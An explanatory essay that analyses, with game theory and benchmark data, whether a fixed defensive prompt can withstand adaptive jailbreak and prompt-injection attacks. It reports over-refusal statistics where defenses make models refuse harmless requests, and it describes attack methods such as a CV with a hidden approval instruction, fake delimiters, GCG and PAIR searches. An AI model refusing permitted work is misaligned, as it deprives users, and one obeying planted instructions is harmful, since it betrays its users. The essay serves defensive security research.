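# Whether a fixed defensive prompt can stay robust against an adapting attacker

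## What a defensive prompt is and how its robustness is measured

A defensive prompt is text that a developer adds to a language model's input to make the model resist attacks. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, like the ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build products on these models, such as customer-service assistants and email sorters, mostly without retraining them. They write instructions in ordinary language and send them to the model along with whatever the customer types. A defensive prompt is the part of those instructions meant for security. It costs little and usually needs no access to the model's internals.

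Developers use a defensive prompt against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these divert the model from the user's task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* that a jailbreaking user works against the system, whereas in an injection the user and the system are both benign and the outside material is the threat.

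*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) gives a harmless example of a defensive prompt. The only forbidden output is the word "purple", and the prompt reads, "Regardless of the input, do not output the word purple." A user who then asks what "pur" joined to "ple" spells is attempting a jailbreak. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection. A recruiter's system asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

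### One sequence of tokens

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page end to end, then passes the result to the model. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) call this step prompt assembling in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*.

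Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database application sends the command separately from what the user typed, so the database engine never runs the typed text as a command. David C points out that a language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. The developer's rule and a sentence on a web page pass through the same computation, and both shift the probabilities of the next token. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. The phone companies fixed that by moving the signals to a separate channel.

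Developers use special markers to label which parts of the input come from the developer, the user or an outside tool, and model makers train their models to give some of these roles priority over others. These labels are not fully reliable. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They found that the model assigned injected text the role it sounded like, whatever its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports on an obvious fix, presenting untrusted text as if a tool had returned it. In a small study of a few common tasks, this did not help and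 often made things worse.

A defensive prompt is part of the same input text as the attack. It can make the unwanted output less likely, but nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will outweigh the attack.

### The main kinds of defensive prompt

The simplest kind of defensive prompt is a written rule. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, telling models to summarize a document and take no instructions from it. The rule made almost no difference with GPT-3.5-Turbo. It helped noticeably with an older model, text-davinci-003, though many attacks still worked. Rules against jailbreaks are similar. Self-Reminder restates the model's safety instructions, and Goal Prioritization tells the model to put safety first. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, warns that the effect of such prompts depends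 heavily on their exact wording.

A second family of methods, which Hines and colleagues call spotlighting, marks off the untrusted text. In the simplest form, the developer puts delimiters, such as double angle brackets, around the document and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a search engine. In this version, the delimiters go around every tool response. Hines and colleagues note that an attacker who learns the delimiters can insert fake ones. Their stronger variants therefore change the untrusted text throughout. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read. GPT-4 mostly handled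 it, but GPT-3.5-Turbo could not read it reliably and did much worse at its ordinary tasks.

Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so that trusted text comes both before and after it. In an agent, the reminder follows each tool response, which makes the input longer each time. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the defense is based on the idea that injections succeed by distracting the model from what the user wanted. But if an injection presents its demand as a necessary step in the user's task, the reminder helps the attacker as much as the user.

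Some defensive prompts are found by computer search and may read as gibberish. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, used software to find a string of 20 tokens that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Their method, called RPO, places this string after the user's text as a defensive suffix. The odd text occasionally affects the answer. In one of their examples, a user asks why cats rub against people's legs, and the model's reply begins by mentioning a possible typographical error in the latter part of the message. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, searched over readable sentences instead. Chen and colleagues created five new tokens that don't correspond to any word. The company that supplies the model tunes the numbers representing these tokens, and developers put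 the tokens before the input when they want the protection.

### Attack success rate and benign utility

The attack success rate is the number of attacks that work divided by the number tried. Studies differ in what they count as one attack. Hines and colleagues counted each document as one. They wrote 1,000, each with a planted instruction to answer with a single keyword, and checked how often the model did so. Other researchers count target behaviors and allow several attempts at each, which can raise the rate considerably. *PISmith* (2026), a study of automated attacks, reports that its attack on a defense called DataFilter succeeded in 49% of cases with one attempt and 71% with ten. If the ten attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to 99.9%, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others. When attempts are independent, even an attack that works 1% of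 the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries.

Measuring robustness also requires deciding whether an attack worked. Checking for the word "purple" is easy, but identifying most harmful content is hard, so researchers usually have a second model judge the answers. When Kim and colleagues tested one widely used judge on ordinary quiz questions, it labeled "Switzerland and the Netherlands" a harmful answer to a question about where Huguenot emigrants first went.

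A low attack success rate is easy to get if nothing else matters. Kim and colleagues note that a system which answers "I don't know" to everything is perfectly safe and useless. Hence the need for a measure of benign utility, meaning how well the defended model still serves ordinary requests. One such measure is the over-refusal rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

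In a different survey also called *SoK* for short, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests. They counted partial refusals as refusals and applied no jailbreak to the harmful requests.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen3.5-4B: harmful requests answered | Qwen3.5-4B: harmless requests refused |
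|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Self-Reminder | 2.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Goal Prioritization | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| RPO suffix | 6.5% | 57.2% | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| Prompt Guard (a filter, not a prompt) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Prompt Guard was the best defense in the table, or tied for best, on harmful requests, but it also refused every harmless one. Self-Reminder nearly tripled refusals of harmless requests on one model and raised them only slightly on the other, so a prompt's side effects depend on the model it protects. The RPO suffix did worse than no defense in all four columns. Zhou and colleagues had found that their suffix caused no unnecessary refusals and only a small drop in conversation quality, but they used different models and test questions. Many of XSTest's harmless requests are written to sound dangerous, so the refusal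 rates in the table probably overstate how often the defended models would refuse harmless requests in everyday use.

Besides causing refusals, a defensive prompt can worsen the answers a model does give. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured a win rate, the share of answers that a judge prefers to those of a reference model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Goal Prioritization cut the average attack success rate by about four-fifths, but the win rate fell from 81% to 34%.

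### Attacks that stay put and attacks that adapt

A static attack is one that was fixed before the defender chose the defense and did not change in response to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker searches for, or redesigns, against the particular defense in place. On Llama-2-chat, the purple rule blocked 86.3% of attacks that Kim and colleagues had optimized without it, but only 0.7% of those they optimized with it in place. Nasr and colleagues criticize most tests of defenses for reusing fixed collections of old attacks. A score on such a collection measures how well a prompt resists attacks that were not designed to beat it.

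How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate how changing each token of an input would change the output, and use that to guide the search. One with less access can see the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. An attacker with the least access sees only the finished answers, as an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does, and has to learn by trial and error.

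Whether an attacker knows the defensive prompt is separate from whether they know the model. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole defense, including the numerical values that represent its special tokens, but can write only in the outside material. An attacker who starts without knowing the prompt may also learn about it. Wang and colleagues observe that if an application assembles every request in the same way, an attacker can try different inputs, watch the responses and gradually infer the structure.

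### The question, and three readings of "robust"

A developer chooses one fixed text and adds it to every request. An attacker may send inputs, look at the responses, and keep searching for an input that succeeds against that text. Can the developer choose a text that keeps the attack success rate low against whatever inputs the attacker finds, while the model still serves ordinary requests well? The answer depends largely on how "robust" is defined.

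Robustness can mean that no attack exists. For the purple rule, this would require that no input of any length the model accepts ever makes it produce the word. Testing can refute such a claim with a single successful attack but can never prove it. Kim and colleagues describe a defense's performance against any one attack as only an upper limit on its strength.

Robustness can also mean that nobody can find an attack within a given budget of queries, computing time or human effort, even if attacks exist. Cryptography relies on this meaning, with budgets beyond any existing computer. The budgets in research on defensive prompts are much smaller. A standard search method called GCG, which requires access to the model's internals, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one attack string of 20 tokens. Kim and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor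 for each of their attack strings. Zhou and colleagues report that 500 steps of GCG generally failed to break their suffix, but this result applies only to that method and that budget. Nasr and colleagues argue convincingly that a defense that fails after a day's work on a cluster of rented processors is not secure in the cryptographic sense. Experiments can at least test whether a defense holds within a budget, provided that the researcher states the budget.

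The weakest standard of robustness requires only that finding a successful attack cost more than the attack is worth. Nobody outside a laboratory would pay for 12 hours of computing to make a chatbot say "purple", but an attacker might pay that to control an assistant that can read a company's mail and send files, even if both have the same defensive prompt. By this standard, robustness depends on the whole deployment, and a developer can improve it without changing the prompt by limiting what the model can do. David C recommends roughly this, because some risk of injection will always remain. A fixed prompt makes the standard harder to meet, because an attack that works today will often work against every copy of the product until the developer changes the prompt, which lets the attacker spread the cost of one search over many uses.

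## The defender moves first: commitment and best response

A developer who ships a product with a fixed defensive prompt moves first, and attackers can study that move before making their own. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in the 1930s to describe a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and then picks a reply.

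*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models attacks on language models as a game with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. A jailbreak scores +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and any other outcome scores 0 for both. *DataSentinel* (2025) treats prompt injection detection as a similar game, in which the attacker adapts to the detector.

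### The game

The defender picks a prompt d from the set of prompts it could deploy. The attacker sees d and picks an attack a from the set of inputs it could send. The attack succeeds with probability s(d, a). The outcome can vary because models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. The sets of prompts and attacks are finite, since a model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on input length, but they are enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens.

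Suppose for now that the attacker cares only about succeeding and the defender only about preventing it. The attacker's best response to d is the attack with the highest chance of success against d. That chance is the worst-case value of the prompt:

worst-case value of d = max over a of s(d, a)

The defender wants the prompt whose worst-case value is lowest, which gives the leader-follower solution:

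min over d of max over a of s(d, a)

To rule out a prompt that simply makes the model refuse everything, the defender chooses only among prompts whose benign utility u(d) reaches some floor u₀:

min over d with u(d) ≥ u₀ of max over a of s(d, a)

Benign utility depends only on the prompt, because ordinary users are not trying to defeat it. Raising the minimum benign utility can rule out prompts but cannot add any, so the best guarantee against an adapting attacker can only get worse or stay the same. A bank's chatbot that can refuse many odd questions and still be useful may get a better guarantee than a medical reference tool built on the same model.

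### Two prompts and two attacks

An invented example shows how much the order of moves can matter. Two prompts reach the utility floor, and the attacker has two attacks. Each entry is the chance that the attack succeeds against that prompt.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A developer who tests only with attack 1, perhaps because it is the one in a public collection, measures an attack success rate of 0.1 for prompt 1 and 0.8 for prompt 2, and ships prompt 1. The attacker sees prompt 1 and switches to attack 2, which succeeds at a rate of 0.9. The static test therefore underestimated the risk of prompt 1 and ranked the two prompts in the wrong order. Prompt 2 is the better commitment because its worst-case rate is 0.8, although that is still a poor guarantee.

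Now suppose the attacker had to commit first. The defender would use prompt 1 against attack 1, limiting the attack's success rate to 0.1, and prompt 2 against attack 2, limiting it to 0.2. The attacker would therefore choose attack 2. The same prompts and attacks give a success rate of 0.8 when the defender moves first.

### Why the side that moves second never does worse

This holds for every such table. Take any prompt d′ and any attack a′. Then

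min over d of s(d, a′) ≤ s(d′, a′) ≤ max over a of s(d′, a)

The smallest entry in a column cannot exceed any other entry in that column, and no entry can exceed the largest in its row. So every column's minimum is at most every row's maximum. That includes the largest column minimum and the smallest row maximum:

max over a of min over d of s(d, a) ≤ min over d of max over a of s(d, a)

In the example, 0.2 ≤ 0.8. The gap of 0.6 is how much either side loses by having to commit to a definite choice first instead of seeing the other side's move before choosing.

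The gap disappears when the table has a saddle point, an entry that is both the largest in its row and the smallest in its column. If attack 2 succeeded against prompt 1 only 15% of the time, that entry would be a saddle point, and the result would be 0.15 whoever moved first. The developer could then publish prompt 1 without giving the attacker an advantage. But a gap of zero doesn't by itself mean the defender is safe, since the gap would also be zero if every attack succeeded 90% of the time against every prompt. The gap also assumes that the defender commits to a single prompt. In the original table, a defender who draws a prompt at random for each request can bring the attacker's success rate below 0.8, because the attacker then knows only the probability of each prompt.

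### Why moving first is often an advantage

In economics the first mover often has an advantage. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm visibly commits to making 6 units, its rival's best reply is to make 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The leader gains because the rival cuts its own output to avoid pushing the price down further.

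Security agencies also plan patrols as leaders. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems that assume an attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target. ARMOR helps police at Los Angeles International Airport decide where to put road checkpoints and dog patrols, and IRIS assigns armed marshals to US flights. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that such patrol systems have saved the US government over $100 million.

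These agencies commit to odds, so an attacker who watches the airport learns how often police cover each terminal but not where they will be tomorrow. A fixed prompt is more like a single checkpoint that never moves, which an attacker could drive around. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that a leader who can commit to odds does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once. (A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own.) The leader could always commit to the odds it would have used in that equilibrium. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two results are equal, so such a leader neither gains nor loses by moving first. A defender who must commit to one prompt can lose by moving first.

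Committing to a single action can still help the leader when the players' interests partly overlap, as a small game from the same paper shows. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays a, which earns it more than b whatever the follower does. The follower plays c, and the leader earns 1. If the leader openly commits to b, the follower switches to d and the leader earns 2. If the leader commits to a coin toss between a and b, it earns 2.5 on average, provided the follower plays d.

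*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the same game with one point added to each of the leader's payoffs. The leader gets 2 without commitment, 3 by committing to the second action and 3.5 by committing to the coin toss, so two-thirds of the gain from commitment needs no randomness. These payoffs contradict the paper's conclusion that a leader limited to deterministic choices gets none of that gain. A fixed prompt could therefore also give the defender a first-mover advantage, but only if the attacker's gain is not simply the defender's loss.

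### When attacks cost effort or attackers have other targets

Real attackers care about more than the defender's losses. Korzhyk and colleagues cite terrorism research in which the attacker also weighs the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value, neither of which may matter much to the defender.

In the example of the two prompts, suppose that a success is worth 1 to the attacker, attack 1 takes no effort, and attack 2 takes effort worth 0.85. Against prompt 1, attack 2 brings the attacker 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 on average and attack 1 brings 0.1, so the attacker uses attack 1. The attacker also uses attack 1 against prompt 2, and succeeds 80% of the time. The defender should therefore ship prompt 1, against which the attacker succeeds only 10% of the time. A developer who looked only at worst-case values would have shipped prompt 2 and let through eight times as many attacks. A developer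 who relied on the static test would have shipped prompt 1, but only by luck, because prompt 1 is the right choice due to the effort attack 2 takes, which the test didn't measure.

Other targets have a similar effect. Suppose both attacks are free again, but the attacker has time for only one target and has an 85% chance of success against another company's product. The attacker's best attack succeeds 90% of the time against prompt 1, so the attacker stays. Against prompt 2 it succeeds only 80% of the time, so the attacker leaves. In this case, a developer using prompt 2 wants attackers to know it, because an attacker who wrongly expected prompt 1 would stay, send attack 2 and succeed 20% of the time. When the attacker leaves, the other company's users bear the harm instead, so this helps the developer but not the public. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg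 Model of AI Security*, build a fuller model in which the attacker chooses how much effort to put into searching, including none.

### Optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking

If attack 2 costs 0.8, both attacks give the attacker a payoff of 0.1 against prompt 1. The attacker is indifferent between them, but the defender is not, because attack 1 succeeds 10% of the time and attack 2 succeeds 90% of the time. An analyst therefore has to assume how the attacker breaks the tie. Under the optimistic convention, which gives a "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The attack on prompt 1 then succeeds 10% of the time, and the defender chooses that prompt. Under the pessimistic or "weak" convention, the follower breaks ties against the leader. The attack on prompt 1 then succeeds 90% of the time, so the defender is better off with prompt 2, where the rate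 is 80%.

Security research usually makes the optimistic assumption that an indifferent attacker will choose the action the defender prefers. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give two reasons for this: a pessimistic equilibrium may not exist, and leaders can often break a tie by adjusting their odds very slightly. The coin-toss game illustrates both. When the leader plays a exactly 50% of the time, the follower is indifferent, and the leader earns 2.5 if the follower plays d but only 0.5 if it plays c. If the leader plays a 49% of the time, the follower strictly prefers d and the leader earns 2.49. The leader earns slightly more by moving closer to 50%, but at 50% a hostile follower can play c, so a pessimistic leader has no best choice.

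The defender cannot always make this slight adjustment. Guo and colleagues construct a patrol example with four targets, where the possible schedules limit how the defender can divide its coverage. The optimistic solution has an expected loss of 1/3. Under every nearby schedule, however, the attacker chooses a target that is worse for the defender, so small changes can only limit the loss to about 2/3. A quite different schedule limits it to about 1/2. The optimistic solution therefore overstates the defender's safety and uses the wrong schedule.

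A developer with a single prompt has no probabilities to adjust, and editing the text changes whole tokens at a time, with effects that are hard to predict. But exact ties between the attacker's best responses should be rare. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that for almost all possible follower payoffs, each commitment to a single action has only one best response. It also shows that when the best commitment randomizes between actions, the follower almost always has another equally good response that hurts the leader.

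Near ties are a greater worry for a fixed prompt than exact ties. When attack 2 costs 0.85, the attacker prefers attack 1 by only 0.05. If the developer has overestimated the cost and it is really 0.75, the attacker will use attack 2, and prompt 1 will fail 90% of the time. Ties do no damage in a game of pure opposition, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

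### An earlier application: spam filters

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies this game to machine learning. The leader is an email provider that trains a spam filter, and the follower is all the senders of email, treated as one player, who can see the filter and rewrite their messages. Earlier researchers had typically assumed that spammers want to damage the filter as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer argue that this is often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of the provider's goal of catching spam without blocking real mail.

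In their model, rewriting costs the sender more the further a message moves from the original. The sender picks the rewrite with the lowest total cost, and the provider solves

min over filters w of max over r in R(w) of loss(w, r)

where R(w) is the set of rewrites that are best for the sender against filter w. The maximum covers only the sender's best responses and leaves out other possible rewrites. The provider thus expects ties to go against it, but doesn't expect the sender to act out of pure malice.

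Nested problems like this are hard to solve even in simple forms. Brückner and Scheffer added conditions under which the sender's reply is given by a formula that shifts each message's features along the direction of the filter's weights. All the best rewrites then look identical to the filter, so it doesn't matter which one the sender picks.

They trained filters on samples from the oldest 4,000 emails in each of four collections and tested them on the later mail in date order. Counting only statistically significant differences, their best Stackelberg filter beat a standard support vector machine 69 times and lost 6 times. It beat a version built for a purely hostile sender 48 times and lost 9 times. Against a filter designed for simultaneous moves, it won 16 times and lost 14 times.

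The spammers in these collections wrote their emails before the filters under test existed, so they could not have been responding to them. The results show that a filter trained to anticipate spammers' responses copes better with years of changing spam, but not how it would fare against someone optimizing against it directly. The method also depends on features that vary smoothly, whereas prompts and attacks consist of discrete tokens, and *DataSentinel* describes optimization over tokens as notoriously hard.

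### What counts as fixed

A defense can be fixed even if different requests get different prompts. Suppose a developer writes a rule f that reads each input and picks a prompt for it. An attacker who sends a now faces the prompt f(a), and succeeds with chance s(f(a), a). If the rule is deterministic, so that the same input always gets the same prompt, the developer has still made one pure commitment. The commitment is to the rule, and an attacker who learns the rule can search for the input that does best against it:

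worst-case value of f = max over a of s(f(a), a)

Such a rule may be much better than any single prompt. In the example, a rule that uses prompt 1 against attack 1 and prompt 2 against attack 2 has a worst-case value of 0.2, the same as the defender would get by moving second. But the rule has to identify each attack from its text. An attacker who knows the rule will look for a version of attack 2 that the rule misclassifies as attack 1. If one exists that works as well as the original, the success rate returns to 0.9. The defender then needs a robust way to identify attacks, which may be no easier to find than a robust prompt.

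Some rules for choosing a prompt look random but are deterministic. A program might turn each input into a scrambled number and use prompt 1 when the number is even. Changing a single space gives a new number, so the attacker can try variants of attack 2 until one gets prompt 1, and that variant will then get prompt 1 every time. In a mixed commitment, the defender draws a prompt at random for each request, so the attacker can't rely on any variant getting a particular prompt.

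Randomness in the model's output doesn't make the commitment mixed, because s(d, a) already includes that randomness. Adding parts to the defense doesn't either, because a prompt, a filter and the model's weights together make one d if none of them changes during the attacker's search. The defender in Han and Zhu's game chooses a new response at each turn of a conversation, but if a deterministic rule generates the responses, an attacker who knows the rule can plan the entire conversation in advance. A prompt that the developer rewrites every month is fixed for a month, which leaves time for many attack searches.

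### If the attacker is less informed, less capable or less hostile

The leader-follower solution assumes that the attacker sees the prompt, can find the best response, and wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. Even when these assumptions fail, the attack success rate against prompt 2 in the example is still at most 0.8, because no attack in the table exceeds that rate. But the actual rate may be much lower, and prompt 2 may no longer be the best choice.

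If attackers can't observe the prompt, the defender loses the role of leader. As Garrido-Merchán writes, "a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader". In the example, no pair of definite choices is then stable. The best response to prompt 1 is attack 2, the best response to attack 2 is prompt 2, the best response to prompt 2 is attack 1, and the best response to attack 1 is prompt 1 again. The success rate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on how well each side guesses.

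However, attackers don't have to read a prompt to respond to it. Sending each attack ten times will usually show which one works. Brückner and Scheffer similarly argue that a spam filter designed for simultaneous moves has no guarantee once the spammer can probe it. In their work on audits of training data, Kim, Choo and colleagues defend the assumption of an informed attacker as a conservative design principle. A policy that is robust when some of it leaks is likely to be robust in milder conditions too.

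Defenders can also lose the benefit of moving first when attackers observe their moves poorly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. A follower who is sure what the leader will do dismisses any surprising observation as noise, so the leader can't influence the follower by changing its action. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if neither side can randomize. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the leader-follower outcome when the noise is small.

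A cost of observation can be just as damaging. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) found that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader, the payoffs are the same as if observation were impossible. These results are a concern for a developer who hopes a strong prompt will deter attackers, because attackers may not bother to find out how strong it is. In a game of pure opposition, by contrast, the defender is not harmed when an attacker sees the prompt poorly.

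No attacker can check 10^100 strings, so a real attacker uses the best attack it can find within some budget. The best fixed prompt can depend on that budget. Prompt 1 is better against an attacker who can find only attack 1, and prompt 2 is better against one who can find both. An attacker's mistakes can only help the defender when their interests are exactly opposed, but they can hurt the defender when the attacker also weighs effort. If attack 2 takes effort worth 0.85, an attacker who wrongly chooses it against prompt 1 lowers its own payoff by only 0.05 but raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Bulinski and colleagues warn of the same danger for leaders who commit to a strategy that leaves the follower close to a tie between responses. The defender can't check every string either, so it has to estimate each prompt's worst-case value from the attacks it can find.

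When the attacker's and defender's aims are not exactly opposed, the defender needs more information. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the leader must know the follower's payoffs to plan well, while the follower needs only to see what the leader has committed to. In the example, the developer must know how much using attack 2 lowers an attacker's payoff, which varies between attackers. Suppose a share q of attackers can use attack 2 with no loss of payoff, and the rest would lose 0.85. The average success rate against prompt 1 is then 0.1 + 0.8q, which stays below prompt 2's 0.8 until q reaches 87.5%. On average, prompt 1 looks safer even if most attackers can use attack 2 with no such loss. But if a single success is enough to do serious harm, such as leaking a customer database, the average is the wrong measure. The share can also change quickly, because once someone publishes attack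 2, other attackers can easily copy it.

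## Optimizing a prompt against a simulated attacker

To find the prompt with the lowest worst-case value, a developer needs to know how well the best attack does against each candidate. Nobody can check every attack, so several research groups have used software to simulate the attacker while other software searches for the prompt. The idea comes from adversarial training, a method for making image classifiers robust in which developers repeatedly generate inputs that fool the current model, then train the model on them. In the prompt version, only the prompt changes. The main early example is Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), the method Zhou and colleagues used to find their defensive suffix.

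### A nested objective

Take a harmful instruction, an attack a that rewrites or extends it, and a suffix d. RPO scores the result with two losses:

attack loss(a, d) = −log p(compliant answer | a, d)

safe loss(a, d) = −log p(refusal | a, d)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a particular text, so each loss is low when that text is likely. The objective is

min over d of safe loss(a\*(d), d), where a\*(d) is the attack with the lowest attack loss against d

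The attacker sees the suffix and picks the attack most likely to make the model comply. The defender picks the suffix that makes refusal most likely under that attack. This is the same leader-follower problem, with the probabilities of two texts used as a proxy for the attack success rate.

The attacker's and defender's losses are not exact opposites, because the model can also produce text that neither complies nor refuses. Suppose one attack gives the compliant text a 30% chance and the refusal 60%, and another gives them 20% and 10%. The simulated attacker picks the first, although the second does more damage to the defender's score. An attack can also make a compliant text likely without producing harmful content. When Zhou and colleagues ran attacks against their finished suffix, some answers agreed to help but were harmless or irrelevant.

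Nothing in RPO's objective rewards good answers to ordinary requests. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, worked on a similar method at the same time and did include such a term. Their method, PAT, looks for a 15-token prefix that minimizes

α × benign loss + (1 − α) × safe loss

The benign loss rises when the prefix makes the model less likely to give the reference answers to ordinary questions. Mo and colleagues took these questions from a collection of real Bing searches. In their tests, a smaller α improved protection against attacks but reduced benign utility.

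### How the search works

RPO starts with an initial suffix of 20 tokens and 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection. It then repeats these steps:

1. Append the current suffix to each instruction.
2. Every 50 steps, generate new attacks with the suffix in place. Two automated methods do this. GCG searches for an attack string token by token, and PAIR has a second language model write a jailbreak, read the target's answer and revise. The program also tries handcrafted jailbreaks from a website where users shared them, but leaves their wording alone.
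3. For each instruction, keep the attack with the lowest attack loss.
4. Use the model's gradients to estimate how replacing each suffix token would change the safe loss, and list the 256 most promising replacements.
5. Try 64 of these at random, compute the exact safe loss for each, and keep the best.

The exact check in the last step matters because gradients describe small changes, and a token can only change into a different token.

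Zhou and colleagues ran 500 steps against Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The program tested 64 replacements per step, or about 32,000 in total, which is an eighth of the 256,000 queries in a standard GCG attack. They report that finding a suffix takes about an eighth as much computation as finding a GCG attack. They attribute this to the model's existing tendency to refuse, but the difference in batch sizes alone would produce that ratio.

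These settings made the simulated attacker weak. It responded to the suffix only about ten times in 500 steps, and between those responses the program improved the suffix against unchanged attacks. Llama-2 was also already a hard target. On the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, PAIR succeeded against the undefended model for 4% of target behaviors, GCG for 2% and the handcrafted jailbreaks for none.

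PAT alternates more evenly. In each of 100 rounds, it updates a 20-token attack string that all the instructions share, then updates the prefix. However, its simulated attacker uses only the GCG method.

### Results on benchmark attacks

Zhou and colleagues first tested the suffix on JailbreakBench, a benchmark with 100 harmful behaviors. Each cell below gives the share of behaviors for which the attack worked, first without the suffix and then with it. They optimized the suffix on Llama-2-7B and used it unchanged on the other models.

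| Model | PAIR | GCG | Handcrafted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 58% → 0% | 79% → 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 34% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The fall from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 is impressive for 20 tokens found on a much smaller model. The result for handcrafted jailbreaks on Vicuna is poor, even though these were among the attacks used in training. Just rephrasing the input with a model cut their success rate to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna, an older open model, had too little safety training for the suffix to build on. The selection step may also have contributed. Llama-2 already refused every handcrafted jailbreak, so these would rarely have had the lowest attack loss, and the suffix would rarely have been optimized against them.

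The gains were smaller on HarmBench, which has 400 behaviors. Zhou and colleagues used six of its attacks, four of which had not been used to optimize RPO. The average attack success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna, from 9.7% to 3.2% on Llama-2, from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's improvement was against GCG. Without it, the average fell only from 18.6% to 17.0%.

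PAIR was in both tests, so unfamiliar attacks cannot be the whole explanation. On GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's success rate by 44 percentage points on JailbreakBench but by only 2.6 points on HarmBench, from 33.8% to 31.2%. The benchmarks use different behaviors and judge models, and one of these differences probably matters more than the suffix does.

### When the attacker knows the prompt

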